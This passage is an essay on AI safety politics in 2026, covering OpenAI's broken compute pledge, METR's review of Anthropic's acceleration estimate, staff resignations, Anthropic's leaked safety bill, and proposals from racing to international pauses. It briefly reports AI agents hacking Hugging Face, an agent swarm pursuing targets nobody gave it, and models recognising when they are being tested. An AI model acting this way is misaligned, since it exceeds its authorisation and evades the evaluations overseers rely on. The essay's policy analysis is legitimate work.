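The best-known safety promise that a company reportedly broke is OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team 20 per cent of its 2023 computing power over four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, the month the team closed. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never fulfilled its pledge. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this report and suggests that OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher may be obsolete. Leike's complaint that the company had given the team too few resources supports Fortune's account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

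OpenAI's pledge could have meant that the team would always have a fifth of the 2023 chips, or that the team would receive an equivalent amount of computing at some point before mid-2027. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet missed its deadline when it disbanded the team, although doing so abandoned the plan that the computing was for.

The pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips would also have become easier to keep as the company added more. If its total computing power tripled every year, that fifth would fall from 20 per cent of the total to about 7 per cent after one year and about 2 per cent after two. If OpenAI was unwilling to give up even a shrinking share, it ranked the team's work well below its other uses for the chips.

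Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company was keeping its pledge, because it did not have to publish how much computing power the team received. The public learned of the shortfall only after OpenAI disbanded the team. By then, the company had had ten months to benefit from the announcement.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Companies can also weaken a commitment by judging for themselves whether it applies yet. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

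In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller private version gave a central estimate of just below 2x for the speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, saw the private version. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models at the time posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

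METR published the review on 5 November alongside a broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigation estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

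In early November, Anthropic said in its public offering documents that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not accept that its current models had already produced the required speed-up.

The August statement was accurate if one accepts Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading because readers could not tell whether the company was far from the threshold or almost at it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

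On the other hand, the public knows about the August discrepancy only because Anthropic let METR see private data and publish its criticism. For a separate review in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A company that only wanted to look safe would have little reason to invite this scrutiny.

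Anthropic was less open in November, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions in exchange for it, though he would have liked fewer. The company's reason is plausible, since a description of how it speeds up research could help its rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine.

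### The resignations of 2026

Several safety staff at the leading companies left in 2026 and explained why. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would be too damaging. As evidence of the danger, Benton cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had not had an incident that severe, which Benton attributes partly to luck.

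Benton says many former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building, and does not accuse them of pretending. According to Benton, they feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm by continuing, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged that current models posed a low risk. Hubinger was giving a personal view and did not answer Coxon's charge of irresponsibility against the company.

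David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because the public relies on those reports to judge OpenAI's models. But a general complaint about culture doesn't show that any particular report was misleading.

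Testimony from former employees has limits because they are likely to be more critical than those who stay, and Benton's new employer exists to check on companies like Anthropic. But employees who stay have more to lose by criticising their company. Former employees' accounts are most convincing where other evidence supports them, as METR's measurements do for Benton's claim that companies are speeding up.

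### Deliberate cover or sincere work that loses?

These cases could mean that companies use safety research to disguise their real priorities, or that people inside the companies sincerely want safety but are overruled when it conflicts with the race to build AI.

Competition explains much of the evidence. OpenAI's team needed chips that the company could also use to build and sell products. Anthropic was open with METR about many embarrassing facts but withheld what might help a rival. Benton describes frightened staff at a company that still keeps up with its competitors. Anthropic also publishes experiments showing that its own models misbehave and that its monitors can miss harmful training data, which would be hard to explain if the research were only a disguise.

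Competition can explain why OpenAI kept its chips for other work, but not why it didn't tell the public that it was falling short. Anthropic could also have written in August that its speed-up was close to 2 without giving away a technical secret. Both companies left outsiders with a better impression than their private information supported, and they would have lost little to rivals by being frank. Anthropic's doubts about its estimate partly excuse it, but it could have published those doubts too.

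The most likely explanation combines the two. The researchers are mostly sincere, competition limits what they get, and the company then describes the result in flattering terms. Nobody has to plan a deception, because the people who describe the work can be different from those who do it. Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about danger, so a separate question is whether their warnings are a sales tactic.

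### Could companies buy goodwill more cheaply?

Defenders of the companies can object that research on extinction risk would be a strange choice for safety-washing, because most people find the subject odd. A company could probably win more approval for less money by making its chatbot fairer or by sharing the benefits of AI. On this view, people who work on those subjects should worry about safety-washing more than people who work on superintelligence should.

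This is a good argument against the idea that companies fund such research mainly to please the general public, but it is weaker if the intended audience is small. Many talented engineers worry about extinction, and a company that appears to share their concern can recruit them more easily. Some of them also advise governments or fund research. The approval of a few thousand such people may matter more to an AI company than mild approval from millions of customers.

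The public has also become more interested. NPR's Huo Jingnan reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) that a resignation from Anthropic and the Hugging Face attack had caught the public's attention. In July, protesters marched through San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Extinction risk is a better subject for public relations now than it was in 2022, when it was probably a poor one.

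The objection also depends on companies paying the full cost of the research, but an announcement costs far less than the work it describes. OpenAI gained attention and recruits by promising 20 per cent of its computing power, and if Fortune is right, it never provided that much. The objection therefore holds for a company only to the extent that outsiders can confirm how much it put into the research.

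How much intent matters depends on what one wants to change. If companies mislead people deliberately, independent audits and penalties for false statements would discourage it. These measures would also help if competition is the main cause, but a company that was honest about underspending on safety might still underspend. Benton thinks the companies would need legal protection to agree on restraint, because such an agreement could currently break competition law.

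## Whether safety warnings and safety rules favour the largest companies

Many critics of the technology industry think that talk of AI safety mainly benefits the largest companies. They make three independent claims. The first is that companies warn about catastrophe as marketing. The second is that safety rules shut out smaller rivals who can't afford to comply, a kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The third is that safety research needs models and computing power that only a few companies have. Surveys and personal histories can show whether people believe the warnings they give, but not who gains from them, because a sincere warning can still lead to rules that help the company that gave it.

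### The critics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a group that studies the social consequences of AI, says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She argues that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots do, including through ordinary errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud, and cybersecurity researchers say someone recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government.

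Khlaaf also accuses AI companies of using national security as "a cover" for gaining power and funding. The AI Now Institute argues that companies which present themselves as defenders of the nation can dismiss any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest and make themselves look too strategically important to fail.

On this explanation, companies want to avoid regulation, whereas if they are trying to shut out rivals, they want more of it. Both explanations can be right if companies want rules that look strict but cost them little, or that cost their rivals more. A company's general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the details of the rules it asks for are much better evidence.

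### Did the companies invent the fear?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls three versions of the claim that AI companies' safety warnings are marketing "clearly false". In one, companies talk about extinction because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to run an office. In another, they want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the warnings frighten governments into letting only a few well-connected companies build AI.

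Alexander's first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, turned to activism in 2023. Hinton left Google the same year to warn about AI full-time. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander counts Hinton as independent, but since Hinton was at Google until then, he is better evidence that some people give up a company job in order to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo did so when he left OpenAI in 2024, refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company even though he knew this could cost him $2 million in shares.

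Alexander also argues that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would prevent an arms race and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

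This is strong evidence that Amodei did not make up the danger to attract customers. But a person can believe a warning for years and later notice that it also impresses investors. The evidence also has little bearing on the complaint about distraction, because an article about extinction takes up the same newspaper space whether or not the executive it quotes is sincere.

Alexander's last argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Election spending partly supports this. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to the group Public First, while Leading the Future, a political fund backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. If strict safety rules were an obvious way for the industry to protect its profits, more of its money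 would probably go to candidates who want them. The comparison is less informative about Anthropic, which could gain from rules that other investors dislike.

### What AI researchers believe

Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains that the participants, who answered in 2024, had all published at leading AI venues. Alexander reports that most were academics. Over half put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent thought safety research should have a higher priority.

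An earlier round in 2023 had 2,778 participants. Grace's team gave each of them one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked about future AI advances without a time limit, while another asked only about the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance above 10 per cent.

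A typical answer was much lower than those shares might suggest. Among the 1,321 people who answered the version without a time limit, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean.

Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that Grace's team checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the team could only compare groups by traits it already knew, and it didn't know what people who ignored the survey thought about extinction. Self-selection can have a large effect. When people who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the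 question beforehand, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the main ideas in AI safety. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the fear is common among AI researchers than that it is correct.

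Alexander only needs to show that the fear is common, since a marketing campaign by a few companies would not easily explain why so many academics share it. To support his stronger claim, that independent experts are just as worried as company employees, he would need separate results for the two groups, but the figures he quotes combine them. Believing in the danger also doesn't imply support for any particular rule. The researchers in the 2023 round disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the next five years would be better for humanity.

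In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Voters might want that because they believe the AI companies' warnings or because they distrust the companies, so the poll does not show how well the warnings work as marketing.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft shows what a company known for its safety warnings asked for in private.

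Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

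Safety advocates were among the fiercest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected their main objections:

- Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available.
- Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected a race to the bottom among auditors. They could certify themselves, and the companies they audited could pay them, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.
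- Nat Purser of AVERI objected that the draft would override many state safety laws without creating a federal system that could adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards of its own, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim thought some provisions, including those on company security and on AI that automates AI research, were better than those in the main bill then before Congress. But he concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

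Anthropic had taken a tougher position in public. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June the company told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reported that after the leak, a spokesperson said the draft represented the framework Anthropic had been promoting since June and called its proposals "sensible policies".

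Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wants in law. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill. He objects that lawmakers might treat this one as a starting point for negotiation, and that Anthropic seemed content with a compromise he considers unacceptable.

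Hashim and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic was trying to protect itself from the government. It had some reason to, since it was already in a dispute with the US military over how the government may use its models. Officials able to halt a model without a judge's approval could use that power to punish a company they disliked. But this concern doesn't explain why auditors should certify themselves.

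The draft does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture well. A company trying to crush small rivals would ask for expensive licences and demanding audits, but this draft would have made audits cheap and models hard to block for every developer. It is closer to what AI Now describes, in which a company gains a reputation for safety while limiting what the government can do to it.

Groups that want strict rules also tend to distrust the companies. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other organisations asked Senate leaders to ensure that the government, "not AI companies", sets binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would have denied them much of this, so the safety movement and the companies are not a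 single lobby.

The investor David Sacks thought the draft threatened small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks warned that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years.

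One solution is to add a financial test. The framework Anthropic published in June used the same computing limit, but Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

### What safety rules would cost large and small developers

Rules favour large companies when complying costs every company about the same. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, a company with $100 million in annual revenue spends 10 per cent of it on them, while one with $10 billion spends 0.1 per cent. If companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt, the smaller company pays nothing, and a company just over the limit pays about 2 per cent.

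California's legislators used this kind of exemption in SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they first proposed that the duties of a "large developer" should start at $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening startups. A coalition of the state's Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the version described in a later Assembly analysis, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million, which helped medium-sized companies, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which helped the largest ones.

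Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law. If large companies had been trying to win rules that only they could afford, they would have wanted the most burdensome proposals to pass.

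In December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards and accept liability for unintended actions by their models |
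| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |

How much these bills cost a small developer depends first on whether they apply to it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into tiers. Anyone who trained a large enough model, even with no revenue, had to publish safety information and report incidents. Only the top tier, about five companies, had to keep a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment. The tiers put the heaviest costs on the largest companies. They also covered rich startups that train powerful models before selling anything, which a revenue-only test would miss.

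Compliance costs are also small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. For a challenger that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $10 million compliance bill would equal 1 per cent of that budget, and the challenger would struggle far more to buy the chips. The claim that safety rules protect the leaders from such challengers therefore needs evidence that compliance would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

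Delay could cost that much. If a regulator took three months to approve a model, the same challenger would spend $250 million while it waited and might have no other product to sell. An established company could keep selling its older models. Of the three bills, MONITOR creates the greatest risk of this kind because it requires approval before every release of an advanced model. A deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce the problem.

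Large penalties can also hit small companies harder. According to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), the July version of FRONTIER set a maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. At that rate, a single violation would use up a startup's $100 million in ten days. But a company can avoid the penalty by obeying the order, so the penalty is a much smaller burden than a cost that every company has to pay.

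The SAFE AI Act might spare small developers the price of an outside audit, because the government would do the testing. But one of its provisions could help the leading companies, depending on the form it takes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford point out that the regulator could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Suppose one company's models score 100 on a measure of capability and a rival's score 50. If neither company may more than double its score each year, the rival can never catch up with a leader that grows at the limit. It could catch up if the rule instead barred both companies from going above 200 for now. Regulators could therefore slow development without locking in the leaders' advantage, provided they limit the level of capability or allow companies that are behind to grow faster.

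All three bills would let states keep stronger laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Keeping those laws protects the public from weak federal rules, but small companies have fewer lawyers to deal with several sets of requirements. Large companies have good reasons to want a single national standard, and startups often share this interest.

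### Who can do the research

The claim about research is the most accurate, although some useful alignment research is cheap. When Chen and colleagues used AI systems as researchers to repair faults in small open models, each trial needed one processor for half an hour. Five of these AI researchers working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960 per fault, which a university could afford. But the AI researchers ran on one of Anthropic's models, so a university that copied the method would probably become a customer of a frontier company.

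Outsiders depend on the companies even more when studying the most capable models. A customer can ask such a model questions but can't examine its internal computations or see how its developer trained it. Even METR's investigation of Anthropic depended on private data the company chose to share. Superalignment research needs this access more than most safety work does because it is about the most capable systems.

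Public money could make researchers less dependent, but the sums under discussion are small. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models. That is less than Leading the Future planned to spend on one year's elections. The draft would also make a national AI research resource permanent, possibly with private donations, which could bring back some of the dependence. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing.

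More computing power would let universities and nonprofits run larger experiments on open models, but they would still need a company's permission, or a law requiring access, to study its unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but this would help independent researchers only if the evaluators were free to share their findings.

Companies don't have to publish what they spend on alignment, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the field they fund. If that share is large, the companies can influence which problems researchers study, even without interfering with the results. For example, they have little reason to fund work that might show they should not build the next model. But stopping alignment research would do little to help smaller rivals, because the largest companies would still own the models and the chips.

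## Proposed responses, from leaving the companies to a coordinated pause

People who fear superintelligence disagree mainly about where alignment research should happen and whether anyone can slow the companies down. Few of them want researchers to drop alignment while companies keep building. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three abilities that would make advanced AI safer to develop: making each new level of capability safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding development back when the danger is too great. Alignment research contributes mostly to the first, and people who doubt that anyone will hold development back have to rely more on that research.

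### Staying at a leading company

Researchers who stay at a leading company are often betting that nobody will stop the race in time. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants a fallback in case governments fail to agree to a pause. In this fallback, Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of those that don't. Shortly before anyone can build superintelligence, they stop together and use their lead to do alignment research. Just before their rivals catch up, they release a system they hope is aligned.

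Waiting that long would let researchers experiment on AI that is almost superintelligent instead of weaker stand-ins, but they would not have much time. Alexander gives the examples of one company with a six-month lead and two companies that share a two-month lead. One of Lermen's commenters expected AI to make alignment research at most three times as fast. At that rate, researchers could do 18 months of work at the present speed in the first case and 6 months in the second.

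Plan C assumes all four premises of the case for superalignment, including the optimistic premise that researchers can find methods that work. If they can do so within months, the world gets an aligned superintelligence instead of a careless company's product. The power objection still applies, because the system would belong to whichever company won.

The plan's biggest weakness is the shortage of time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. The companies would also have to keep their promise to stop, with rivals close behind and nobody able to enforce it. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous and wants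 people to work on ensuring that the companies would follow it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives another reason for staying in front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. The example about recruits is believable, but only practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind will spread this way.

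### Does Plan C amount to racing?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks it does. His essay *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares Plan C with an openly nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin says that Alexander's version is far more thoughtful, but that the two plans are functionally almost identical. Both are based on the idea that powerful AI is dangerous, so the good side should hurry to build it first.

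Buterin also objects on moral grounds, drawing on Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to settle disputes with methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of this ideal. Any company or country that thinks itself the responsible one could adopt the plan, and if they all did, they would end up in a race.

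Alexander answered that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he does not think the better side should then surrender. Likewise, he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

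Pace (2026) quotes this answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' group or arrest its members too.

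Pace's comparison allows for the possibility that a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone by accident. Alexander's example of Ukraine leaves this out, because Ukraine's army poses no such risk. Whether a careful company should compete depends partly on how its presence changes its rivals' behaviour. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company, with a 30 per cent chance, enters the race and wins half the time. The overall chance falls to 45 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall chance is back at 60 per cent. Alexander is right that a better competitor can make the world safer, but its good intentions alone do not show that it will.

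### Leaving

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He recalls playing down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He accepts that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects the argument that each company or country must win it before a worse one does.

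Like supporters of alignment research, Bengio accepts that superintelligence could escape human control, but he does not accept that a leading company is the right place to prevent it. His letter also relies on parts of the racing and cover objections. A researcher who resigns stops helping to make the next model easier to sell and no longer adds to the company's reputation for caution. If enough people left, companies would have trouble replacing their skills, and the public would have more reason to demand limits. At least one of the autumn's resignations attracted wide attention.

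In his essay, Alexander mainly argues against the strictest form of this position, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Under SURA, safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals continue, and safety-minded countries must restrict AI even if other countries don't. Employees should also quit, including alignment researchers and people at companies they consider better than the competition. Alexander thinks this would sacrifice Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

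Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the opposite presumption, that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may not happen and that the world should prepare for that. But not everyone has to work on that preparation, so some people can campaign while others work on alignment. He expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls to stop will help on balance even if governments never agree on a pause.

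The case for leaving is weakest for alignment researchers at the most careful company. If only the worried employees resign, those who worry least will decide whether the next model is safe. This objection is weaker for capabilities researchers, because losing a cautious one also slows the company down. Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree less about practical choices than the titles of their pieces suggest, since both want a global pause and neither thinks everyone should work on the same thing.

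### A pause by one company

A company could also pause training on its own and see whether others follow. Geoffrey Irving, whose team at OpenAI got RLHF working on language models, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause, and describes a stronger one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). In his version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to follow.

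The company could define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits every company. It could adapt the definition later as others joined. Irving also argues that simply stopping may be easier for a company than promising to pause once its rivals do. To keep such a promise, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and how they would respond, and Irving argues that companies seldom act on such evidence.

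This plan is based on the view that competition drives the danger but is not hopeless. In the terms of Plan C, the company uses part of its lead early. If it pauses for two months and rivals join, everyone gets 24 months for alignment research. If they don't join, the company has done two months of alignment research now and has two fewer months for it just before superintelligence. If early and late months are equally useful, the company loses nothing from a failed pause. If Alexander is right that late months are more useful, and each is worth three early ones, it loses the equivalent of four early months. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that rivals join is above one in seven.

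The calculation leaves out the risk that the company might misjudge when to resume, which Irving's critics would worry about most. Rivals could say encouraging things and keep training in secret. The decision to restart needs the same ambiguous evidence that Irving says companies are bad at acting on, so his plan only postpones that difficulty. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work, and describes ways for each side to check the other.

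*Coordinated pausing*, a paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes a way to make the decision to pause less dependent on guesswork. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This would give every developer the same signal to stop, but only if the tests work, and models now often recognise that they are being tested.

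### An international halt

MIRI wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence everywhere at once. Its researchers published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect, but people would keep access to existing AI.

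Supporters of a halt accept that a misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity and that current training methods would fail to align one, but they reject the premise that somebody will build one soon whatever governments do. If the halt held, alignment researchers could work for decades without a deadline set by the leading company, and nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with. The coalition would still need strong powers over chips and research, so the treaty would have to prevent its members from misusing them.

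Limits on computing power also weaken over time. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous system every year, then after five years developers could build it with about 3 per cent of the original amount. The draft therefore covers research as well as chips, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find a few scientists with a new idea.

Many critics think the treaty would never get that far. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects common criticisms of a similar proposal, and the first two are that America would never agree and that China would never agree. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. A slowdown could therefore be popular in the United States, though people who say AI is developing too fast have not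 necessarily accepted the sacrifices involved in stopping it.

Lifland suggests that the United States start without a treaty by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause carried out by a country, and it has a similar problem, because a slow negotiation is hard to tell from a failed one.

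Some opponents of a pause fear that it would last too long. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now advances mainly because investment keeps growing, and that a pause would probably become a long AI winter because investors' momentum would be hard to regain. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, partly because everyone alive would eventually die without it.

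Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to become permanent. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. Investment in AI has collapsed before and recovered, which also supports Grace's view. However, a pause could delay treatments until it is too late for people who are old or seriously ill now, and wolajacy is right to count this against a pause.

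### Agreed limits on the pace of progress

The heads of the leading companies have moved towards a position between racing and stopping. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face a swarm of agents had pursued targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

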